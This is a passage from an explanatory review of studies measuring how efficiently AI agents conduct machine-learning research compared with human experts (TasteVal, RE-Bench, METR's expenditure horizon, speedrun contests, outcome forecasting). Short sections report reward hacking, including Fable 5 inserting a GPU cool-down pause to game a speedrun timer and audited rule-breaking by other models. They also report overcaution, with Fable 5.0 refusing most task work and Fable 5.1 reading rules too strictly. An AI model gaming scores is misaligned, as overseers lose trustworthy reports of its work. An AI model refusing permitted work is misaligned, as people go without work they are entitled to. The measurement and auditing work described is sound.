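Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 GPU hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. It is the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval lies above 1, the point where a model matches the experts. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 probably did better than the experts too, but their intervals extend below 1, so the experts could still be ahead. The results also don't show that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 is worse than the experts, because their intervals extend above 1.

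*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. TasteVal's October results include neither model, so Opus 5.5 may no longer be the best at choosing experiments.

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4, released in June 2023, and Opus 5.5. It doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The table is roughly consistent with the recent rate, as the multiplier rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, about three doublings, in just over nine months. That period runs from GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025 to 22 September 2026, when METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5.

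The statistical evidence for a change in the trend is strong. When Jaffe and Sherburn simulated data with no change in trend, fewer than one simulation in a thousand produced an apparent break as large as the one in the real data. The date of the change is less certain. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of resampled versions of their data and at GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The earlier doubling time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2.

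The recent median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when the researchers compared every model directly with the experts, linked the models in other ways, or left out the two newest models. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled datasets still showed a break.

Some of the recent growth may come from letting models think longer, which TasteVal's compute budget doesn't count. Opus 4.5 had a limit of 24,000 thinking tokens, whereas later Opus models ran at their maximum reasoning setting. For Opus 5.0, raising that setting alone from low to maximum increased the compute multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29.

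### Why final scores rose more slowly

The performance multiplier has grown less dramatically, doubling about every 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8) with no significant acceleration. Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts, but its final results are only 14% better.

Both figures can be right because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, so that an expert scores 0.8 after 10 GPU hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. An agent that is always 0.1 ahead reaches each of these scores in half the time, so it is twice as compute-efficient, but after 40 hours it scores 1.1, only 10% more than the expert. An agent four times as efficient as the expert would score 20% more at that point, and one eight times as efficient would score 30% more.

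If each doubling of compute adds b to the score and the agent leads by d, the compute multiplier is 2^(d/b). A lead of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 2 when b is 0.1, but 32 when b is 0.02. On tasks where more compute barely helps, a small lead in score, even one due to luck, therefore produces a very large compute multiplier.

TasteVal's own figures are close to the example. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by almost two doublings and the performance multiplier rose by 0.22, or about 0.11 per doubling. The gain per doubling was larger among weaker models, at about 0.27 from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2. These are averages over eight quite different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

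This suggests another explanation for the acceleration. If returns to compute shrink as scores approach and pass the expert level, steady growth in final scores will make the compute multiplier grow faster and faster. The break in December 2025 might then be partly due to the shape of the score curves, and not only to faster progress in the models. But the lack of a significant break in final scores doesn't prove that they grew steadily. The most likely date for a break in those scores was also 11 December 2025, and 17 models may be too few to detect a modest change.

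The compute multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that is short of GPUs, because it measures how much compute an agent can save. For someone who has 40 GPU hours for a single project and wants the best possible result, the performance multiplier is more relevant, and it shows a much smaller advantage.

### What an attempt costs

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Both figures include charges for all the language models used and GPU time at $2.50 an hour. The expert figure also includes a salary of $119 an hour, or about $8,000 for the median 67 hours of work.

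At that price, 40 GPU hours cost $100, roughly a third of the cost of an Opus 5.5 attempt but only 1% of the cost of an expert's attempt. Giving both sides the same GPU hours therefore leaves the agent with a far smaller total budget. Agents could also become cheaper without getting worse. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made better use of prompt caching, which avoids paying full price to process the same text again. This cut the Researcher model's charges to about a fifth without changing its measured performance.

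### How much the result depends on the tasks

Eight tasks are a small sample for a claim about general research ability, and this is the main reason the intervals are so wide. Jaffe and Sherburn say that a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5's average of 2.3 may therefore include tasks on which it needed more compute than the expert. If the overall figure were a geometric mean, raising one task's multiplier from 1 to 100 would increase it by 78%. Running the same eight tasks more times would do little to reduce this uncertainty.

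The trend is more reliable than any single model's figure. A different set of tasks would tend to raise or lower many models' multipliers together, so the growth rate would change less than the multipliers themselves. The researchers are also more confident in the doubling time than in individual multipliers.

The researchers keep all eight tasks private so that future models can't learn the answers from their training data. This makes results from different years easier to compare, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests, look for flaws in the scoring or judge how typical the tasks are. They can inspect only the multilingual sample task. The paper acknowledges that the results may overstate the models' ability, because the tasks are easy to score and need only one GPU. The models can also see their scores while they work, and the two models tested without this feedback did worse,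 although the difference was not statistically significant.

TasteVal also doesn't measure skill at choosing a problem, because every Researcher receives the same one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe research on experimental taste as showing that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months. That claim goes beyond TasteVal's evidence, because directing one's own research includes deciding what to study. In their own political economy test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

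The trend also doesn't account for refusals. The researchers left out Fable 5.0 because it refused to do much of the work on most of the tasks. A laboratory would get no benefit from a model's judgment on work that the model refuses to do.

Cheating probably explains little of the lead. The researchers audited submissions and ignored those that broke the rules, for example by training on the validation data. They found reward hacking (getting a better score by breaking the rules or exploiting the scoring) in none of the attempts by Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The highest rate in the main group of 20 models was 10%, for Kimi K2.5. Some models may have been too cautious. In about half of the 16 Fable 5.1 attempts that the researchers examined, the model speculated about how a grader would treat its submission. It often chose the stricter reading of the rules, so it could have missed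 some legitimate improvements.

### How much it depends on the experts

The result also depends on which experts took part. Human performance varied a great deal, and the best human result on most tasks came from only a few attempts. The published intervals account for variation across tasks and repeated model attempts, but they omit variation among experts because they treat the reference results, including the experts', as fixed.

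To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose experts' compute efficiency, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best of three experts would then typically be about 1.8 times as efficient as an average expert, and the best of ten about 2.9 times. If Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three, it would be about four times as efficient as an average expert but only about 1.4 times as efficient as the best of ten. The true spread may be larger or smaller. The claim that AI beats human experts therefore depends a good deal on whether it refers to typical experts or the best ones.

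The set-up may also have suited the models better than the experts. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments in each expert attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the experts' rejections were for descriptions with too little detail. The experts' rejection rate fell with practice and was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back, because a rejected description uses no compute. But experts who were still learning to work with the Coder may also have planned their early runs less well, and those runs did use compute.

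The experts also relied more on the Liaison than the models did. All of them asked it questions, with a median of 28 per attempt, while 31% of the models' attempts included no questions. Experts used to checking their own code and logs may have found it harder to work from reports. But the experts had some advantages in judgment, such as being more careful about noise.

Another possible bias is that the Coder, the Liaison and both monitors are all Anthropic models. Anthropic's models might write descriptions that an Anthropic Coder can follow more easily. The results show little sign of a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third among the models in the standard set-up, and the monitor rejected an average of only 0.6 of its experiments per attempt, about the same as for Opus 5.5. Repeating part of the comparison with another company's Coder would be a better test.

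### One agent doing both jobs

Separating the two roles could also hide some of a model's ability. A Researcher that can't read the code might miss a bug or an odd pattern in the data that would have changed its next decision. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It wrote and ran its own code in Claude Code, read the logs and submitted solutions, with the same limits on GPU hours and elapsed time. It attempted each of the eight tasks six times.

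Opus 4.8 had almost the same compute multiplier when it directed the separate Coder (0.84) as when it worked alone (0.80). The ratio between the two was 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67. This rules out a very large effect, but working alone could still have made the model up to about 45% more efficient or 40% less efficient. The comparison was also imperfect because the model working alone used its maximum reasoning setting for coding too, while the separate Coder used a lower one.

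The single agent reached that result with about three times as many training runs as the multi-agent system, but it scored its work only half as often and was slightly more likely to chase random changes in the validation score. Its language-model charges were $101 per attempt, compared with $190, because it needed no separate Coder, Liaison or monitors.

The check used only one model, the same one that served as the Coder. An older model such as GPT-4 would probably do much worse alone, because it would have to write all the code itself. A newer one might do better alone, because in the main experiment it had to rely on a Coder weaker than itself. The experts had no equivalent check, so it is unclear whether they would have needed less compute writing their own code.

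## Does the comparison change with larger budgets or when all costs are counted?

In the tests that varied the budget and also measured human progress, agents did better than experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found this with 2024 models, and METR found it again in July 2026 with newer models in a contest to train a small language model faster. Neither test included any of the models that beat the experts in TasteVal, which used a single compute budget. Some newer models keep improving their results for days, but the tests that show this don't measure what people would achieve for the same money.

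### RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) or training GPT-2 to answer questions. Each participant gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s and a way to score progress. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the benchmark's reference solutions. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

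With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32-hour comparison uses best-of-k, which takes the highest score among k independent attempts. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people, while an agent's could be the best of 64 half-hour attempts. No attempt can build on another, so extra attempts help only if their results vary.

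Part of the experts' late gain may therefore come from taking the best of several attempts. Going from eight hours to 32 gives the experts four attempts instead of one. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above a single attempt. An agent making half-hour attempts goes from 16 attempts to 64, which raises its expected best score by only about 0.6 of a standard deviation. This estimate is rough because most of the agents' actual scores were close to zero and a few were very high.

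Speed probably explains the agents' early lead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so an agent could test many ideas while an expert was still reading the code. Both models wrote kernels that beat those of all nine experts on that task. But repeated attempts don't help if the model never thinks of the right approach, whereas four experts may try four different ones.

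Agents and experts had similar access to GPUs because they worked equal hours on the same machines, but the agents were much cheaper. Equal spending would have allowed the agents more attempts and might have narrowed the gap at 32 hours. The agents' scores also come from models that are now two years old, so they don't show at what budget experts would overtake a current agent.

### The expenditure horizon

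Experts also cost far more than agents in TasteVal, even though both get the same number of GPU hours. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts labour, tokens and experiments in dollars. To find it, METR plots progress against total spending for people and for an agent. The horizon is the highest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people with the same budget.

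Suppose people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend. An agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more. People need $2,500 to catch up, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. But a sensible team would spend only $500 on the agent and then pay people to continue, which saves $2,000.

METR explains why a second $500 wouldn't buy another 1% by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second agent of the same height. On this view, an agent will also look weaker on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

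The horizon exists only if the two curves cross. If an agent beat people at every budget, METR would need another measure, such as the amount people spend to reach a given score divided by the amount the agent spends. This ratio is TasteVal's compute multiplier with dollars in place of GPU hours.

### What a 1% improvement costs

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

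To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two contributors who had together set 25 of the records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that made training 9.8% faster in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

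The true figure is probably higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of their 18 records. Including this time would more than double the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews. METR also left out GPU costs, but these were much smaller. The same contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for all 18 records, which is under 5% of the labour cost if each record took 24 hours.

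METR then let six models work alone for up to five days, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and GPU time. They started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and could use 32 H100s at once. METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times because seed noise had made the original scores look better than they were. After these checks, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster.

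The table shows how the two best agents' horizons change with the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's main estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons are very uncertain, but the finding that agents fall behind is more robust. If a 1% improvement costs people $5,000, twice METR's estimate, then $10,000 buys 2%, still more than either agent achieved. But if each 1% costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 would still have been ahead of them when its budget ran out.

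The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes, and METR estimated from the review that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth adding to the contest code. That leaves improvements of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the exact error target too closely, such as stopping at the first check where the model reached it, but praised some of the work, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data.

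METR's set-up probably made the agents look less efficient than they could be. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, and METR thinks constant access to 32 GPUs encouraged wasteful runs. But cheaper experiments might not change the horizon much. In the earlier example, an agent that found its 1% improvement for $250 instead of $500 would still have a horizon of $2,500, because people would still need to spend that much to catch up. The agent would have to find further improvements to extend its horizon.

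### Where the improvements came from

Another METR analysis suggests why further improvements were hard to find. With help from Claude Code, a researcher sorted the first 77 speedrun records by the depth of the change and the source of the idea. Depth ranged from shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, to breakthroughs that other researchers widely adopted. Ideas were either imported (existing techniques used directly), adapted (existing techniques that needed significant changes), or invented (new ideas from the contest itself).

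Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These multiply to roughly the whole 31-fold speed-up. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the optimizer Muon, which companies later used to train much larger models. A third of the later records were inventions. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up takes people about eight times as much work from an invention as from an import.

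An agent that mainly applies known techniques should therefore do well on a fresh task and struggle late in a contest, when most of the easy ones have already been used. METR's agents started at record 78, which may be one reason Opus 4.8 did so poorly there, although it came close to the experts in TasteVal.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate in depth and used imported or adapted ideas. This is weak evidence that agents can't invent, because METR found that a random sample of recent human records was similar. The teams didn't disclose how much compute their agents used, so we can't tell from these records whether the results justified the compute. One agent did catch a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code was ignoring a setting.

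### Larger searches and newer models

The company Prime Intellect tested whether far more compute would help. It used another track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner reaches the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human solution. At TasteVal's price of $2.50 per GPU hour, the search would have cost about $35,000 for 2% fewer steps, though Prime Intellect used machines that were otherwise idle.

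The agents also depended on human ideas. They could read other contestants' proposals, and Opus 4.7's best solution relied on Contra-Muon, a method that a human contestant had published. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. So the extra compute helped the agents tune and combine methods, but they didn't produce a successful new one.

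Later models did better on the same kind of task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models, with a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. The table shows the best attempt by some of the models. The last column shows what share of the gap the agent closed between the baseline and the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length in days | Gap closed |
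|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following 7.7 days. The extra time roughly doubled its total gain, although its progress slowed to about 37 steps a day. No model matched the human record, which many contestants contributed to over a long period. An expenditure horizon can't be calculated without an estimate of what their work cost. The models' attempts varied in length, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

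Fable 5 also beat older models in a contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Researchers at Fulcrum, a company that studies long-running agents, gave each model five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 cut the record training time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. It mainly did this by starting training on smaller images, a known technique that earlier record-holders hadn't used. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. The previous record came from Hiverge, a company that builds AI research agents, so it may not be a purely human baseline.

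The larger budget also led to false progress. After using about half its tokens, Fable 5 declared its work on the best solution complete. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it added a 60-second pause so that the GPU could cool down before the timer started. Fulcrum removed such gains before calculating the 7.6%. Without this audit, a chart of progress against spending could keep rising after real progress had stopped.

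Extra resources don't always help newer models. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a judge model's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Fable 5 did best with small budgets but gained nothing from the largest one, where it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6. Because the budget limited scores rather than GPU hours, an agent could level off here and still benefit from more compute elsewhere.

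METR's July horizons probably understate what the newest models can do. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results in its summary of pre-release tests. It based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest, together with information from Anthropic. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

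### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares people working alone with agents working alone, but a laboratory can combine them. When the agent runs out of ideas, a person might supply a new one, which the agent could then test and tune. The combination should do better than either alone if people use the agent well, although people sometimes work less effectively with AI help than without it.

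For its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with agents using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

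This figure shows how much a better model helps the person using it. Measuring how much the person helps the model would require comparing the participants' results with those of Fable 5 working alone on the same script and budget. The eight-hour limit also applies to human attention, not total spending, so some of the speed-up could come from extra compute if participants with Fable 5 left it running more experiments while they did something else.

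Prime Intellect's results give only a rough idea of how much human help adds. In its May search, staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. One early intervention that mattered a lot was telling the agents to keep improving after each record. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in that search, while the newer Opus 4.8 got down to only 3,018 in its autonomous attempt. But the May search lasted two weeks and Opus 4.8's attempt lasted three days, so the extra time, the human help, or both could explain the difference.

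## Can agents tell which experiments will pay off before running them?

Current models predict the results of machine-learning experiments better than chance, but not accurately enough to replace running them. They pick the better of two candidates more reliably than they forecast exact scores. Even so, an agent that ranked its candidates before running any of them matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

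### What a prediction is worth

An agent can save compute by skipping experiments whose results it can foresee, and even rougher predictions can help it choose which ones to run. Suppose an agent has 15 ideas whose effects follow a bell curve, and enough compute to test only one. The best of the 15 will on average be about 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical idea. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which picking the idea with the best prediction captures a share of that gain equal to the correlation between predictions and results. With a correlation of 0.7, the agent's pick would be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical idea. To do as well without predictions, an agent would need to test five or six ideas and keep the best.

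An agent finds out that its prediction was wrong only by running the experiment, so it gets no sign of its mistake when it skips a good idea.

### Predicting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting on 1,173 TasteVal experiments from 120 attempts on four of the eight tasks. People had proposed some of the experiments and models the rest. Each model under test received the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, and had to predict the experiment's validation score.

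The tasks use different units, so the researchers divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If the earlier scores were 3.0, 2.8 and 2.9, the average change is 0.15, and a prediction that misses by 0.06 has a scaled error of 0.4. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors couldn't dominate the average, then averaged within each task and across tasks.

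Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. No method can reach zero error, because results vary with the random seed. The researchers reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds and estimated a minimum error of 0.211. The true minimum is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description.

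Models now have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half the gap between the 0.608 baseline and the floor, or a little over 40% of the gap from the stronger 0.561 baseline. The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. From a fitted curve, Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031).

The compute multiplier grew much faster over the same period. Small gains in forecasting may save a lot of compute, or the newer models may have improved mainly in other ways, such as proposing better experiments. The prediction study can't separate these explanations.

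A low error also doesn't guarantee good choices. If most experiments improve the score slightly, a model could beat both baselines by always predicting a slight improvement, without knowing which experiment would help most. The study included only experiments that the coding agent had completed successfully, so it doesn't test whether models can foresee failures. It has no human forecasts for comparison either.

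### Predicting the effect of one change

Bansal and colleagues' test is closer to the choice an agent faces. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight Kaggle tasks. In one case, Fable 5.1 added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first model's, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea, and the exact edit. The researchers analysed the 269 ideas with usable results. They divided each score change by the standard deviation of score changes on the same task.

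In the table, variance explained is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. The last column applies the simple model from the 15-idea example.

| Model | Variance explained | Direction right | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 36% |

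Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variance on a task about detecting toxic comments but 39% on one about recognizing dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% to 2%. An agent can't easily estimate how accurate its forecasts will be on a new task.

The results probably also overstate how well the models would do in ordinary research. To get a wide spread of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to be plausible proposals that would worsen the score. A working agent tries only to improve its score, so its ideas should have more similar scores and be harder to rank.

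Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But an agent choosing an experiment has only the prediction to go on, and the paper's figures imply some overestimation when predictions are used to estimate outcomes. Each additional standard deviation of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted went with only about 0.8 of actual improvement (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). An agent should therefore discount a predicted gain a little when weighing it against the GPU hours the experiment would use.

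More reasoning helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 35% of the variance at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. Models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which matters because a research agent often has to judge its own proposals.

### Research preference models

The research preference model that Foster and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added to AIRA is an ordinary language model with no extra training. They had it rank candidates because language models gave unreliable forecasts of exact results in early tests. With the preference model, AIRA works as follows:

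1. AIRA selects the program with the best validation score so far.
2. It writes 15 new versions of that program instead of the usual one.
3. The preference model compares the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament. For each comparison it reads both plans, both programs, and earlier solutions with their scores.
4. AIRA runs only the winner in full and adds the result to its search tree.

The simpler preference model chooses between candidates by reasoning alone. It is instructed to pick the one likely to lead to the best score after several rounds of improvement, so a candidate with an easily fixed bug can beat one that works but has little room to improve.

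The other version runs pilots before deciding. A pilot agent gets a copy of AIRA's working environment, including a GPU, and writes quick tests of the candidates. It might train for fewer epochs (passes through the data), use less data, or, if a candidate combines several models' predictions, test only one of those models. After the agent reports its findings, the language model is called again and either suggests the most useful next test or ends the pilots. In a final call, it picks a winner based on all the findings. The pilot agents tended to stop early, so Foster and colleagues told them they had 45 minutes when the real limit was five. AIRA used pilots when writing first drafts and improvements but not when fixing crashes.

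The researchers tested both versions on 20 text and tabular tasks from AIRS-Bench, a collection of machine-learning problems from published papers. They ran ten attempts per task, each with 24 hours on an H200 GPU. Scores use a logarithmic scale on which 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates, so the gains didn't come from a stronger judge.

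| How AIRA chose among its candidates | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (equivalent to ordinary AIRA) | 0.684 | 24 |
| Reasoning only | 0.711 | 14.88 |
| Reasoning after pilots | 0.729 | 15.50 |
| Best validation score after running all 15 | 0.748 | – |
| Best hidden test score after running all 15 | 0.759 | – |

The last two rows are upper bounds, not practical methods, because they count only the time spent running the winner. The reasoning-only version achieved about 42% of the possible gain over choosing by validation scores, and the version with pilots achieved about 70%. Pilots took time early in each attempt, so that version started slowly but did better later. Reasoning alone would therefore suit a short budget better.

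Both versions cut the compute needed to match the unguided result by more than a third, but the evidence that they improve final scores is weaker. A randomly chosen attempt with either version would beat a randomly chosen unguided attempt at the same task about 59% of the time. The 95% intervals barely exclude 50%, with lower limits of 50.7% for reasoning alone and 50.2% with pilots. Because the two versions did almost equally well on this measure, the advantage of pilots over reasoning alone is uncertain. Counting the language model's thinking time, which the main scores leave out, would lower the reasoning-only score from 0.711 to 0.708.

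### Where the rankings fail

Foster and colleagues separately measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier AIRA attempts at other tasks. A choice was correct if that candidate led to the higher test score, counting later programs built on it. By reasoning alone, GPT-5 chose correctly 64.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 67.4%. A final judge that read all three models' reasoning reached 69.4%. With five-minute pilots, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%.

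Leaving out near-ties inflated the reasoning-only figures as well. On a similar set that included them, GPT-5 scored only 59.0% by reasoning alone, even after automatic tuning of its instructions. The correct answers also favour candidates that looked good early, since AIRA had spent more effort building on those.

When the models' reasoning mentioned earlier results, they were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% when it didn't. When it discussed a candidate's architecture, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% when it didn't. This suggests that models judge better from evidence than from general ideas about what should work. But pairs with relevant earlier results may have been easier to judge.

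Pilots went wrong when they removed something a candidate depended on. Accuracy dropped sharply when the pilot agent left out a learning-rate schedule (a plan for changing the learning rate during training) or simplified data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). Pilots on a sample of the data were less reliable than pilots on all of it. Agents also tried to repeat the evaluation on several splits of the data but often ran out of time.

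The end-to-end results come from one agent, one fairly small model and one benchmark. A stronger model might rank candidates better, but it might also propose fewer bad ones, leaving the preference model less to filter out.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes two other systems that use predictions differently. ForeAgent predicts which of two solutions is better and then verifies the prediction. WMRL uses predicted results as rewards when training research agents. Prediction errors could do more damage in WMRL, because the agent might learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates.

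### Forecasting a run that has already started

An agent can also start several runs and use their early results to decide which to finish. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of the curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, description and code, and had them predict the rest. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error from repeating the last value seen, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than repeating that value.

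On smooth loss curves, which track prediction error during training, the best language model scored 0.66. A curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment scored 0.62, so for these curves an agent could use that program, which uses less compute and predicts nearly as well. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13.

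The models' predictions reflected some knowledge of training beyond how to extend a curve. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part of the run shown to the models. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible part was right for only 46% of pairs. Information about related runs also cut the error in predicted loss curves by 39%.

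In a small trial on groups of pretraining runs with different settings, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run in each group that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. The chosen runs ended very close to the best available result. Continuing the runs that were currently ahead would have taken more compute to reach that result. The forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget in the two comparisons. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, so these forecasts are more useful for choosing among runs that train successfully than for identifying failures.

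### Models against human experts

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared a model with people at predicting which of two competing research ideas had performed better on more benchmarks. They took the pairs of ideas from conference papers and removed the results. Their system combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 past pairs. For the human predictions, they recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, and five of them voted on each of 45 pairs in their own area.

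The system chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). The experts' majority vote was correct in 22 (48.9%), about what guessing would give. The difference could be partly luck. If only the best expert on each topic is counted, chosen after the fact, the experts got 27 right. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and read only summaries, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would judge ideas they had studied closely.

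The system did better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, with 77% accuracy, while untuned models got about half right. The untuned models may have had some skill, though Wen and colleagues treat their score as no better than guessing. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea when they swapped the order, and a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25% under that rule.

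Published papers mostly report ideas that worked, which could make their outcomes easier to guess. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons, in which researchers had implemented a new idea and measured it against a baseline. The system was right in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

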